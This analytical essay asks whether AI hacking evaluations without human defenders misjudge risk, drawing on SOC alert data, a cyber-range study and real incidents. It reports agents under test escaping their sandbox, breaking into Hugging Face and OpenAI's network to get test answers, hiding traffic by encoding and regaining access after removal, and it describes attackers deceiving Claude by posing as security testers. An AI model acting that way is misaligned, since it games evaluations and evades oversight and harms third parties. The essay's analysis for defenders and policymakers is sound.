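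Some intruders last so long because they settle where monitoring software can't run. Internet routers and other devices at the edge of a network often can't run endpoint protection, and neither can many hypervisors, the software that runs many virtual computers on one physical machine. Intrusions involving BRICKSTORM, a backdoor that spies install on such devices, lasted 393 days on average. Many companies delete their logs after 90 days, so by the time they discover the intruder, they can no longer find out how he got in. The value of a is close to zero for attack steps on these devices, and a larger or more alert SOC doesn't help until it gets data from them.

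Some criminals divide up the work of extorting a company. One group breaks in, for instance with a fake browser update, and a second group carries out the extortion. Mandiant found that the median time between the break-in and the second group's access fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Kutscher explains that the first group now often installs the second group's tools during the break-in. Defenders still have longer than 22 seconds to save the company, because the second group has to find its way around. But the eight hours in which an alert concerned only a minor infection have mostly gone, so an analyst who leaves such alerts until the next day takes a bigger risk than in 2022.

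### Alerts nobody reads

Someone could argue that undefended ranges are realistic even if most large companies have monitoring, because the monitoring makes little difference. If a security operations centre (SOC) gets more alerts than it can read, most of the alerts an intruder triggers go unread, and the attack proceeds as it would on a range with no SOC.

People make claims about how well real organisations are defended with more confidence than the evidence supports. Shah and colleagues studied a real security operations centre that normally had almost no spare capacity, but it was only one centre. According to techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*, the NCSC's Early Warning service matched and sent over 50 million security events to organisations in twelve months, or around 137,000 a day. Most of these can't have been break-ins, because the service told only 8,500 organisations of a suspected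 compromise. It is unknown how many of the events anyone read.

DSIT also commissioned 44 longer interviews, carried out in October and November 2025. The organisations typically had software that monitored phishing attacks but rarely used it to track or analyse the results. One small company in the information and communication sector had no systematic monitoring of attempted breaches, even though it was very aware of the risk. At a healthcare charity, the IT team learned from employees' complaints that phishing was increasing. The interviews aren't statistically representative, but they illustrate how a business can be among the 48% that DSIT counts as monitored and still have an r close to zero.

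Some experimental evidence suggests that false alarms help attackers. In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, from September 2026, the attack program Lore attacked a simulated network of 37 computers for two hours at a time. Lore began on a computer that the defenders could not monitor or act on, somewhat like the edge devices in Mandiant's cases. The defenders were mostly automated. Every 30 seconds they received any new alerts and could either shut down one computer or cut it off from other parts of the network.

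In some sessions the network also had simulated employees who sent emails and opened files, and a simulated administrator who occasionally logged in to other people's machines, much as an intruder would. The researchers first ran the network with no attacker, so every sign of an attack was a false alarm. In any 30 seconds, each kind of sign they tracked had a 1.7% chance of appearing falsely without employees and a 3.3% chance with them. Over two hours, that makes about four false alarms of each kind without employees and eight with them.

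When Lore headed straight for its target, two of the three automatic defenders let it do 59% and 76% more damage with employees on the network than without. The researchers suggest that Lore may have gained time while the defenders dealt with false alarms. The third defender, which had trained on data containing random false alarms and missed signals, allowed about as much damage with employees as without.

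If that explanation is right, a defender's r is higher on an empty range than it would be in a working office. Most of the experiments with AI defenders used networks without employees, so they probably overstate how much those defenders would help a company. The third defender's result suggests that practice with false alarms can fix at least part of the problem.

Even if a SOC neglects most of its alerts, it may need to act on only one to stop an attack. In the formula, a team that handles one alert in five halves the attacker's success rate. An attacker that sets off more alerts seems to have even worse odds. Against the AI attacker that set off 4,157 alerts in the April experiments, a team that acted on one alert in a thousand, chosen at random, would have had a 98% chance of acting on at least one of that attacker's alerts.

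That 98% is too high, because the 4,157 alerts from one attack are far from independent. They may appear on the analyst's screen as a single item marked "repeated failed logins", and if she has learned to ignore that item, she ignores them all. The chance of detection depends on how many separate occasions the attacker gives someone to become suspicious. An attack that passes through several departments and takes over several accounts might give five or ten.

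A SOC also can't raise r just by taking more alerts seriously. Mandiant advises companies to treat routine malware alerts as high-priority, because a second group of criminals may already be inside. This is sensible for any single alert, but a team already at its limit that does this for every alert will get to each one later. Mandiant also recommends combining related alerts and adding context to them, which seems more promising because analysts then have fewer alerts to review and more information about each.

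Once an analyst has read the alert, somebody has to be allowed to disconnect the server. Sam Thornton of the security company Bridewell advises companies to decide in advance who can authorise containment that might interrupt services, ITPro reports. Three quarters of UK businesses have no formal incident response plan. At such a company, an analyst might understand what is happening within ten minutes and then spend two hours trying to reach a director. In the formula, this counts as a failure to act in time. The delay matters a lot when the attacker needs only five hours for the whole job.

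### When the cure costs more than the attack

The September study is also the most direct measurement of defenders' mistakes, because the researchers scored the effects of the attacker's and the defender's actions separately. An outside party rated each type of computer from 1 to 5 for how much the confidentiality, integrity and availability of its data matter. At every step, the defender lost points equal to the confidentiality and integrity ratings of each computer Lore controlled. It also lost points equal to the availability rating of each computer that was shut down, or half that rating if the computer was only cut off from the rest of the network.

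The study comprised 134 sessions, about 30 for each type of automatic defender. One "defender" did nothing at all. A simple rule acted on every computer that showed a sign of attack. Two agents had learned by trial and error in a simulator, one of them with the false alarms mentioned above. The five experienced log readers also took a turn. The Guided version of Lore takes the shortest path to its target, and the Exploratory version wanders. These are the average costs with simulated employees on the network:

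| Defender | Guided: attack cost | Guided: defence cost | Guided: total | Exploratory: attack cost | Exploratory: defence cost | Exploratory: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 2,883 | 0 | 2,883 | 10,875 | 0 | 10,875 |
| Simple rule | 1,479 | 8,046 | 9,525 | 2,050 | 10,107 | 12,157 |
| Trained agent | 1,435 | 11,770 | 13,205 | 1,815 | 12,456 | 14,270 |
| Agent trained with false alarms | 1,655 | 4,157 | 5,812 | 3,032 | 5,565 | 8,597 |
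| People | 2,141 | 815 | 2,956 | 1,806 | 1,069 | 2,875 |

Every defender reduced the damage from the attack. If attack cost is the only measure, leaving out the defender would overstate the danger by a factor of 1.3 to 2 for the Guided attacker and 3.6 to 6 for the Exploratory one.

In total, though, all three automatic defenders did more harm than doing nothing against the Guided attacker, because they kept shutting down computers that were fine. The trained agent saved the company about half of the attack cost but caused outages that cost eight times what it saved. Leaving out the defender here understates the total harm by a factor of between 2 and 4.6. With these defenders, the response normally cost more than the harm it prevented.

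People were much better at avoiding unnecessary action. They had by far the lowest defence cost of any defender that acted, and they cut the total cost by about three quarters against the Exploratory attacker. Against the Guided attacker, they did slightly worse than if they had done nothing, but only three people faced that attacker and the difference is far too small to be meaningful.

These totals depend on a judgement that an hour without a server is about as bad as an hour with an intruder on it. The researchers acknowledge that their scenario gives availability a lot of weight. A laboratory with valuable secrets would weigh the two differently. Against the Guided attacker, the human defenders would do as well as doing nothing if the company cared 10% more about the intruder than the ratings assume. For the best automatic defender to do as well as doing nothing, the company would have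 to care 3.4 times as much as the ratings assume. Neither the people nor the agents could take small steps such as resetting one password, and a real team's response would probably be less disruptive. The defending agents were also small specialised programs, so their results don't transfer to language models, although language-model defenders made similar mistakes in the June experiments.

Defensive software can cause outages without any attack. In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's endpoint protection software crashed millions of Windows computers worldwide. Surveys of victims are little help in estimating how common smaller accidents of this kind are. In DSIT's survey, 11% of businesses that had noticed a breach or attack said it stopped staff from doing their normal work, but DSIT doesn't separate disruption caused by the intruder from disruption caused by the response.

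This matters because a defender can always raise r by acting more readily. The trained agent acted in 15% of the 30-second steps, while the more cautious one, which had trained with false alarms, acted in 6%. The first agent let through less damage against the Exploratory attacker, but the second cost the company much less overall. A company that loses money whenever a server is down has good reason to prefer the cautious agent, or an analyst who waits for a second sign before disconnecting anything. Its r will then be lower than its team could achieve, and every minute of waiting helps an attacker who needs only a few hours.

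## AI-driven intrusions on live networks

The defenders in real incidents had customers to serve, took weekends off and didn't know an attack was coming. The incidents can therefore show whether ordinary defenders noticed an AI attacker and stopped it in time, but not what the same attack would have achieved without defenders, because nobody repeats it under those conditions.

An incident is evidence that tests without defenders overstate the danger if defenders stopped an attack that would otherwise have succeeded. If the attack succeeded anyway, adding those defenders to a test would not have changed the score. An incident is evidence that such tests understate the danger if it includes harm that can't occur without defenders, such as an outage caused by their response.

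### Thirty targets and a handful of break-ins

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that the company calls GTG-1002 and believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed that the group was using Claude Code to attack technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The operators told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. They also split the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless on their own.

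Claude did 80–90% of the hands-on work. People picked the targets and approved the main decisions, such as moving from scouting to exploitation. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes.

The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. If that means five, the success rate was about 17%. The difference between this and the 30% that Mythos Preview achieved on The Last Ones in April 2026 doesn't measure the effect of real defenders, because the group used an older model against different targets. Anthropic also banned the group's accounts as it found them over ten days, which may have stopped some attacks that were about to succeed.

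Anthropic doesn't explain why the other attacks failed. Claude sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or discoveries that were already public information, so some attacks may have failed for reasons unrelated to the targets' defences.

Anthropic also doesn't say whether any target's security team noticed the attack. Some may not have, because the group seems to have passed its access on to other teams once it had the information it wanted. If so, nobody at those organisations had shut the group out by the time it took the information. The attack wasn't especially quiet. It relied on standard scanners and password crackers, and at its peak Claude was handling several operations a second, though these were probably spread over many targets.

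Anthropic eventually detected the sustained activity. The AI developer was in effect an active defender, of a kind that cyber ranges also leave out. This defense protects against attackers who rent a model from a company that monitors its use, but not against those who run an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on their own machines.

### Six hundred firewalls

AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes a much less skilled attacker. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, found that a Russian-speaking individual or small group had compromised more than 600 FortiGate devices in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026. These devices are firewalls, which control the traffic between an organisation's network and the internet.

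The attacker (or attackers) got into the firewalls without exploiting a flaw in them, by scanning the internet for exposed administration pages and trying commonly reused passwords on devices that required only a password. AI-written scripts then decoded each device's settings, which contained more passwords and a map of the network behind it. The attacker used these to log in to the internal network and tried to take over the central account system and the backup servers, probably in preparation for ransomware.

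AI acted less independently here than in the GTG-1002 campaign. The attacker got plans and tools from at least two commercial models. He once gave a model the complete layout of a victim's network, including working passwords, and asked how to get further. But he struggled whenever conditions differed from the plan.

AWS reports that the attacker moved on to softer targets when he met hardened networks or more sophisticated defences, which fits the earlier argument about attackers who choose weak targets. However, the obstacles that AWS describes in detail are all matters of configuration. The attacker's notes list patched services, closed ports and exploits that didn't fit the victim's operating system, and they describe one confirmed victim's most important machines as "well-protected". AWS doesn't describe a security team catching the attacker and removing him. On this evidence, the better-defended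 targets would have been just as safe with nobody watching, and testers could have predicted that using a hardened range without defenders.

AWS does not say how many targets the attacker tried. An automated scan of the internet could reach an enormous number, so the success rate may be tiny despite the 600 successes. The 600 are also devices, and some organisations owned several of them. The attacker took over the central account systems of "multiple" organisations, which may be far fewer than 600.

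Amazon found the campaign because the attacker had left attack plans and victims' data, unencrypted, on a server that anyone could reach. Amazon doesn't report that any victim noticed first. If the attacker had been more careful, the campaign might still be unknown.

### The Department for Work and Pensions

Defenders' clearest apparent success came in the attack on the UK's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and pensions to millions of people. The Korea Times' *UK's biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by cyberattack* (2026) dates the first detection to the night of Thursday 26 November. The department then took a range of services offline as a precaution, and several were still down on Saturday. The department described the incident as an attempt to gain unauthorised access and said there was no evidence that anyone's personal details had leaked.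 Payments continued as normal.

IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that AI tools appeared to have enabled the attack. Investigators had not confirmed this, and the government had not named the tools. Burnham was also using the incident to argue for human control over advanced AI.

His claim is plausible. The NCSC has reported a marked rise since September in attacks that use "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that let an AI model operate ordinary hacking tools and adjust to the results. It said these attacks exploit old weaknesses and do nothing an ordinary attacker couldn't, but are faster, cheaper and more persistent. Some caused downtime or gave the attacker a foothold. But a general rise is weak evidence about one particular attack.

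If Burnham is right, defenders noticed an AI-assisted intruder and acted, apparently before it took anything. No theft was known by the end of November, but investigators were still checking whether the attackers had accessed or removed information. Neither article gives the time of entry, so the intruder could have been inside for minutes or months before defenders noticed.

The response itself prevented some people from attending appointments or updating their circumstances, and the department promised not to penalise them. A few days of disruption was justified if the attack would otherwise have exposed the benefit records of millions of people. But if the attack was going to fail anyway, the disruption was most of the damage, and a range without defenders would have recorded none of it.

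### Fifty-eight hours at Hugging Face

Agents under test at OpenAI carried out the best-documented AI intrusion. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models with reduced safeguards on ExploitGym, which requires a model to find and exploit software flaws. The agents escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to find the test's answers. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces Hugging Face's summary of its forensic work, which recovered about 17,600 actions by the agents between 9 and 13 July.

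The agents spent the first two days mostly outside Hugging Face, building a base on other people's systems. OpenAI's technical report gives the times of what followed. At 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July, the agents extracted some secrets from a Hugging Face server. At 16:07 they ran their first command on a Hugging Face server, and less than 13 hours later they had administrator-level access to several groups of machines. By 17:28 on Sunday they had downloaded the largest of the private test files they were looking for.

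The last recorded action came at 14:14 on Monday, after the security team had cut off network access, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), an IT company's summary of Hugging Face's full account. Hugging Face's defenders therefore did catch the intruder and throw it out, about 58 hours after it first got in. But the agents had needed at most 37 hours to get the file. (They gained nothing from it. OpenAI later found that all this effort had not improved their test scores.)

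The delay occurred even though there were alerts to act on. In noze's account, several security tools raised signals during the attack, but these weren't given high enough priority or combined into one picture while it was going on. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the detection to an AI model that sorts the company's security alerts and connected several of them. Both accounts can be true if the model connected the alerts late. The company has since changed its system so that a serious alert reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that it couldn't count on this during the weekend of the attack.

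The AI defenders on the June test ranges noticed their attackers in about 35 minutes. If Hugging Face had shut the agents out that soon after their first command, it would have stopped them more than three hours before they gained full control of a server at 19:53. A range with a defender that fast would probably have recorded a failure for an attack that succeeded in reality.

The agents were also hard to trace. They sent their commands through public websites and datasets on Hugging Face itself, which don't look suspicious, and encoded the contents. A simple search of the logs turned up only a quarter of the stolen secrets that investigators found after working out the encoding. Safeguards on leading commercial AI models blocked the investigators' requests to analyse the attack, because attack code looks much the same whether a defender or an attacker submits it. Hugging Face had to run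 an open-weight model on its own machines instead.

Configuration also played a large part. One stolen credential gave the agents full control of several groups of machines because somebody had mistakenly given a shared account too many rights. Fixing that would have slowed the agents even if no defenders had been watching.

### OpenAI's own alerts

The agents attacked OpenAI's research network as well, and they started weeks earlier. OpenAI had monitoring, and people read the alerts.

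In late May, an internal team saw an agent getting onto the internet when it shouldn't have and using an improvised message board where agents were sharing information. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the leaders who handled a later security incident didn't know how significant this was. On 26 June, agents took administrator control of Artifactory, a server that supplied them with software packages. The next day, a monitoring tool flagged a scan of the network. Responders correctly traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and advised that there was no need to stop it. The agents carried on until their own traffic knocked the server out on 4 July.

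In the formula for success on a monitored network, this alert counts as one that nobody acted on in time, although somebody read it promptly and understood much of what was happening. This case was unusual because the intruder belonged to the company and was supposed to be hacking something. A bank's analysts wouldn't knowingly let an attacker continue, but they might if they mistook the attacker for security testers the bank had hired.

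On 5 July, responders discovered that the agents controlled the server. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and closed the flaw. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and just after midnight UTC the agents were back on the internet by another route. At Hugging Face, too, the agent seems to have rebuilt its access whenever defenders closed one path, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face*.

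This is a problem for the formula, which assumes that an attack ends once someone acts on an alert. If throwing the intruder out works only half the time, the good SOC in the earlier example would hold the attacker on The Last Ones to 27% instead of 12%, compared with 60% when there are no defenders.

The cleanup was incomplete. On 19 July, agents running a different model found key material that earlier agents had left on the server and used it to regain administrator access. The RAND researchers had warned that this could happen.

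The same day, a Sunday, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert at 12:03 UTC, shortly after five in the morning in San Francisco. Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials belonging to the monitoring tool, and gained full control of an underlying machine. An agent also solved its assigned test problem at 17:34.

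If an alert had gone off at the start of GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on Zero Energy, a team as quick as OpenAI's would have been 16 minutes too late. The same team would have had plenty of time in the median run.

OpenAI didn't connect its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had announced it, so this time the victim noticed before the AI developer did. But OpenAI says its own investigation identified two smaller victims: a user of a storage service that OpenAI doesn't name, and a customer of the cloud company Modal whose application didn't require a login.

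### Medicare and the misconfigured tests

An OpenAI agent also entered the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026. OpenAI knew about it in August and reported it to the Australian government in September. The order of events suggests that nobody in Australia had recognised it as an intrusion by an AI agent, although the portal's defenders could have blocked the agent without knowing that it was an AI.

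Models from Anthropic and Google also entered companies' systems during misconfigured tests. These break-ins show that real networks can be vulnerable to the models. Whether leaving defenders out of tests matters depends on what the companies' security teams noticed and did, and the break-ins alone don't show that.

The table gives the answers for the cases with enough detail to compare.

| Case | Who noticed first | Time from entry to discovery | Did defenders stop it? | Tried and breached |
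|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | Anthropic, as far as is known | Not reported | Anthropic banned the accounts; victims' part not reported | About 30 tried, "a handful" breached |
| FortiGate firewalls | Amazon, as far as is known | Not reported; the campaign lasted 39 days | No case reported | Tried unknown; over 600 devices breached |
| Work and Pensions (AI role unconfirmed) | Apparently the department | Not reported | Apparently, by taking services offline | One known target; extent of access unclear |
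| Hugging Face | Hugging Face | At most 58 hours, including the response | Yes, but after the agents had the test data | One company, breached |
| OpenAI's research network | OpenAI | About a day for the June takeover | Not in June; on 5 July, but the agents returned; again from 19 July | One company, breached repeatedly |
| Medicare portal | Apparently OpenAI | June to August | Not established | One portal, entered |

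### The attacks missing from the record

No case with a confirmed AI role shows a security team stopping the attacker before it achieved its goal. This doesn't mean security teams can't do so, because some attacks are more likely to become public than others.

As with Mandiant's cases, the record mostly lacks attacks that nobody ever notices, which makes defenders look better than they are. It also lacks most of the attacks that a good SOC shuts down within minutes, which has the opposite effect. This second gap may be especially wide for AI attacks, because an analyst who stops one early may never learn that an AI was behind it.

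These gaps can hide almost any rate of success. Suppose that defenders stop 800 of 1,000 AI attacks, and that the public hears about 1% of the stopped attacks and 20% of the successful ones. The public record then contains 8 stopped attacks and 40 successful ones. Now suppose that defenders stop only 200 of the 1,000, and that the public hears about 8% of the stopped attacks and, because many victims never notice, only 10% of the successful ones. The record then contains 16 stopped attacks and 80 successful ones. In both cases, one in six known attacks was stopped, although defenders stopped four times as many attacks in the first case.

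Who finds the attacks also matters. Anthropic could see GTG-1002 because the group was using Claude, the only model whose use the company says it can see. Malpedia, an online catalogue of malicious software, attaches 37 group labels to Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse. Some of those groups may not have broken into networks, but one developer can apparently find a lot of misuse by looking at its own customers. Attackers who use a downloaded model don't appear in such reports unless a victim or an outsider finds them.

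A developer's discovery of an intrusion is also weak evidence about whether the victims noticed it. Anthropic may have noticed GTG-1002 before any victim did, or several victims may have noticed and kept quiet. Once the developer bans the accounts, nobody will find out how long the victims would have taken to notice the intrusion themselves.

The record probably also overrepresents careless attackers. Amazon, for example, could describe its attacker in detail because he left his files in the open. Anyone who uses the record to judge how noisy AI attackers are will therefore overestimate how many of them security teams would catch.

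Victims often can't tell whether an attacker used AI. Hugging Face inferred that its attacker had from thousands of rapid actions across many short-lived machines, but didn't know which model was responsible until OpenAI came forward. AWS recognised AI-written code partly by its pointless comments. An attacker who worked slowly and tidied up the code could appear not to have used AI, whether or not defenders stopped the attack.

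Some of these problems are less severe for breaches by agents under test, because the developer can search the agents' logs afterwards and may find a break-in that the victim never noticed. These breaches are therefore a fairer sample for estimating how often victims notice, provided that developers search all their logs and publish what they find. But the sample is very small, the agents weren't criminals trying to make money, and some of them ran with far more persistence than a company would normally pay for.

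The GTG-1002 case could have produced better evidence. Anthropic had a list of roughly 30 targets, which the attackers had chosen before anyone knew which attacks would succeed. Anthropic could have asked each target whether its security team noticed the attack, when, and how it responded. That would have given up to 30 observations of real defenders against one AI attacker, including cases where the attack failed. Some targets would have refused to answer, but we would learn more about r from even ten replies than from all the incidents above.

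### Which way the cases point

The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions is the best candidate for evidence that tests without defenders overstate the danger. If AI was involved and the intruder would otherwise have reached the records, the department's defenders prevented a success that such a test would have counted. But the attack is also the best candidate for evidence that these tests understate the danger, because taking services offline did harm that they can't measure. Judging which effect was larger requires the investigation's findings on how far the intruder got.

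The Hugging Face intrusion gives limited support to the view that tests without defenders overstate the danger. The defenders didn't keep the agents from the test data, so a test scored on that goal would have had the same result without them. But they ended an intrusion that had reached source code and production passwords and might have become much worse. Someone who had counted on a technically capable company to stop the agents in time would have discounted the danger too much, the mistake described earlier.

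The June attack on OpenAI's own network is weaker evidence, because responders thought it was a harmless part of a test and let it continue. It still shows that an attack on a monitored network can go unstopped for a week, which is a reason against adjusting test results heavily for the absence of defenders.

The remaining cases support neither claim. We don't know what the victims of GTG-1002 noticed, or whether defenders had any part in the attacks that failed. The same is unknown for the Medicare portal and for the companies whose networks were entered during misconfigured tests. The FortiGate campaign is good evidence that weak configuration attracts attackers and that hardening turns some of them away, which matters a great deal when deciding how secure a test range should be. But it includes no known case of a security team making a difference.

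## What the error means for policy decisions

None of these incidents gives a figure for correcting the results of a test without defenders, so officials and executives have to act on those results with only a rough idea of the error. That is often enough, because an error matters only if correcting it would change the decision. For example, a company that would patch a server whether its chance of a break-in was 12% or 60% doesn't need to know which figure is right.

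### Releasing or restricting a model

OpenAI rates its models' hacking ability under its Preparedness Framework and tightens its safeguards as the rating rises. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives two ways for a model to reach Critical, the top rating. One is to find and build "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for "many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". A zero-day exploit is an attack on a flaw that has no patch yet. The other is to "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given "only a high level desired goal".

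Leaving out defenders causes little error about exploits, because an attacker can build them on his own computer, where no security team can see him. The omission matters more for attack strategies. AISI said Zero Energy supports the Critical rating, and Thesis9 reports that AISI pointed in particular to the part of the rating about novel strategies against hardened targets.

The result fits some of those words better than others. The attacks were novel, since AISI had planted no route and the models built their own tools. The models also worked from a goal without hints, although the goal, one administrator's scrambled password, was rather specific. "End-to-end" fits less well, because a configuration error let the models start inside the network, and the test stopped at the password, so they never had to find the company's research files or get them out. AISI also tested only one network,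 not the plural "targets".

OpenAI's post doesn't define "hardened". If it means strongly configured, the missing security team is irrelevant to the rating. If it means protected as well as a good bank, analysts included, then a test on a well-configured but unmonitored network can't show whether the model qualifies. The narrower meaning seems more natural to me, but under it a Critical rating describes a model's skill and doesn't mean that the model can rob a bank.

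In August, OpenAI concluded from its own evaluations and expert assessments that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra, and it paused internal work on the model that didn't yet meet stricter security controls. Tests without defenders suit this standard quite well, since it calls for action without proof of danger. A defender who only stops attacks can't raise the success rate, so leaving one out shouldn't lead evaluators to clear a model they would otherwise have flagged. But it can lead them to flag a model whose attacks security teams would mostly have stopped.

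So the error pushes developers towards too much restriction, which hurts defenders who use the same models to find flaws before attackers do. TechRadar's *Mythos and friends could be a 'net positive' for UK cyber security* reports that Mozilla found 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 with the help of Mythos Preview. An earlier model, Opus 4.6, had found 22 in Firefox 148. The counts aren't directly comparable because the versions differ, but a total ban on Mythos would probably have left many of those 271 flaws in place for longer.

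Anthropic and OpenAI both restricted access to their models instead of withholding them entirely. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a small group of large software companies first. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards and offers a more permissive version to approved security users, whom it still monitors. This makes a mistaken Critical rating much less harmful, at least for defenders who can get approval. A rating that is too low would give every customer a model capable of carrying out attacks, and banning accounts afterwards wouldn't undo the break-ins.

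In the testing framework described earlier, Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind avoid the word "hardened" and propose measuring how far a model cuts the cost of the expensive stages of an attack. They don't propose a rule for when to hold a model back, but a developer could base one on this measure. Much of the saving would come from work on the attacker's own machines, so leaving out the security team would distort the measurement less. The drawbacks are that somebody has to decide how large a saving is too large, and that a cost reduction is harder to explain to a minister than a network break-in.

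### National warnings and advice

Peter Haigh's remarks about capable security teams, vulnerable British networks and slow responses come from his NCSC post *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, which came out on 1 December 2026, the same day as AISI's results. He also wrote that the result did not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

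According to Help Net Security, Haigh advised organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. He also advised them to take systems off the internet if they don't need to be there, patch the rest within hours, and replace old systems that nobody can patch or monitor. Until they replace those old systems, they should assume that an intruder may already be inside. His other recommendations were to protect administrators' accounts, keep tested backups, monitor continuously and rehearse their response. Infosecurity Magazine reports that he acknowledged this advice was more urgent but not new.

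Most of this advice is about hardening, which helps whether or not a range has defenders. The advice about monitoring is more valuable if tests without defenders greatly overstate the danger. In the worked example based on The Last Ones, a good security team cuts the attacker's success rate from 60% to 12%. The test therefore overstates the success rate by 48 percentage points for a company that has such a team. A company without one would lower the rate by the same amount by getting one, so the objection that a security team would have caught the attacker is also a good reason to have one.

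Ministers had addressed a wider audience, with less evidence, when they wrote to businesses on 15 April, after AISI's first tests of Mythos Preview. They told businesses to expect attacks on "ordinary companies, of every size, in every sector", according to Eastern Eye's *3 steps businesses must take to avoid AI cyberattacks*. They asked boards to take direct responsibility for cyber risk and rehearse their response to a serious incident. They also asked businesses to get Cyber Essentials, a government-backed certificate of basic security, and sign up for the NCSC's free Early Warning service.

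The test behind the letter used a weakly configured network that nobody monitored. Such a network is a poor model of a bank's, but many of the smaller firms the ministers wanted to reach also have nobody monitoring theirs. Leaving defenders out of the test therefore does little to weaken the letter's warning to small firms, which was meant to frighten them into fixing old software and weak passwords.

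Eastern Eye reports that AI's hacking capabilities were doubling roughly every four months, which would mean eightfold growth in a year. AISI's own February estimate was 4.7 months, or about sixfold growth. More importantly, AISI measured the length of the hacking tasks a model can finish when nobody is trying to stop it. A business owner who concludes that the number of break-ins will double every four months is going well beyond the evidence.

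National agencies also have to reach organisations with very different defences through one message. In *The AI shift in cyber risk*, the heads of the Five Eyes cyber security agencies (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) tell leaders that "the timeline is not years, it is months". NCSC New Zealand advises organisations to assume they will be compromised and to have monitoring and a response plan ready. A company with a good security team could reasonably reply that it already does this, while a company without one might think the warning is meant for more important organisations. The agencies could reduce both mistakes by adding a sentence for each kind of company. For those without a security team, it could be "if nobody reads your alerts at night, the test result applies to you more or less as it stands".

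### Open-weight models and the price of waiting

A developer can't vet or ban the users of an open-weight model, and nobody can recall one after its developer has published it.

In July, AISI reported that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well at hacking as closed models released 4 to 7 months before them. Through most of 2025 the lag had been 6 to 10 months. Haigh used a lag of 4 to 6 months and concluded that open models with abilities comparable to GPT-6.2 Astra's would probably arrive during 2027. Counted from 17 November 2026, when OpenAI published Astra's safety documentation, that lag would end between mid-March and mid-May 2027.

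A range with human responders would answer many of the questions in the dispute, so it is tempting to wait for one before spending money. But AISI needed five months to build Zero Energy. If a range with responders took as long and AISI began in December, the results would arrive in May 2027, when comparable open models might already be out. (AISI may be further along, since it announced plans for such ranges in April.)

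Whether waiting does harm depends on the lag before comparable open models appear. Suppose a government could help hospitals patch or disconnect their oldest servers in four months. If it waited for a better test and started at the beginning of May, it would finish at the beginning of September. With a lag of ten months, comparable open models would appear in mid-September, so waiting would not leave the hospitals exposed. With a lag of four to six months, the hospitals would be exposed for between three and a half and five and a half months. If the government started on 1 December instead, it would finish by April, and the hospitals would be exposed for two weeks at most.

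Better tests are still useful despite the shorter lag. A developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights has the most reason to wait for a good test, because it can publish later but can't undo publication. However, waiting has limited benefit if other developers don't wait too. A guest commentary from RUSI, a British defence think tank, argued after the release of Mythos Preview that the capability was likely to spread, and pointed to similar systems from OpenAI and the Chinese company 360 Digital Security Group. If that is right, governments have more control over how prepared they are than over whether such models appear.

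The estimate of four to six months is also uncertain. AISI cautioned that its July result doesn't predict whether open models will match the more recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, let alone Astra. Another open model, Kimi K3, trailed the leading American closed models in a joint test by AISI and its US counterpart. AISI's ranges also didn't measure whether models could avoid detection, so open models might be further behind at this than at breaking in, or not behind at all.

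For open models, discounting a test result too heavily is more dangerous than discounting it too little. People who download a model can run thousands of attempts without the developer noticing, and many of them can choose targets that nobody monitors, where leaving defenders out of the test causes no error.

### A bank and a small firm

A monitored bank and an unmonitored small firm should set different budgets in response to the same test result. Invented amounts, combined with the success rates from The Last Ones, show how each could set the wrong budget.

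Suppose the bank faces one serious AI attack a year and would lose £50 million if it succeeded. The bank's good security operations centre limits the attacker to a 12% success rate, so its expected loss is about £6 million a year. Its managers are considering a project that would replace old systems and halve the attacker's chances, at a cost of £10 million a year. If they used the 60% success rate from the undefended test, they would expect the project to save £15 million a year. It would save only about £3 million, so the bank would spend £7 million a year more than it saved.

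The small firm faces one such attack every two years and would lose £50,000 if it succeeded. Nobody watches its network, so the attacker succeeds 60% of the time and the firm's expected loss is £15,000 a year. An outside provider offers to monitor the network for £5,000 a year and would act in time on one alert in five. That would cut the success rate to about 31% and save the firm a little over £7,000 a year. But the owner has read that a capable security team would hold the attacker to 12%. He applies that figure to his own firm, calculates an expected loss of about £3,000 a year, and turns the provider down.

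So the bank loses money by ignoring the missing defender, and the firm loses money by correcting for a defender it doesn't have.

The bank's calculation depends on its team being as good as its managers think. If the analysts are overloaded and act in time on only one alert in twenty, the attacker's success rate is 51% and the £10 million project would save nearly £13 million. The bank can test this by hiring people to attack it, preferably at a weekend, without telling the analysts. It would learn more about its own risk from that test than from another Zero Energy result.

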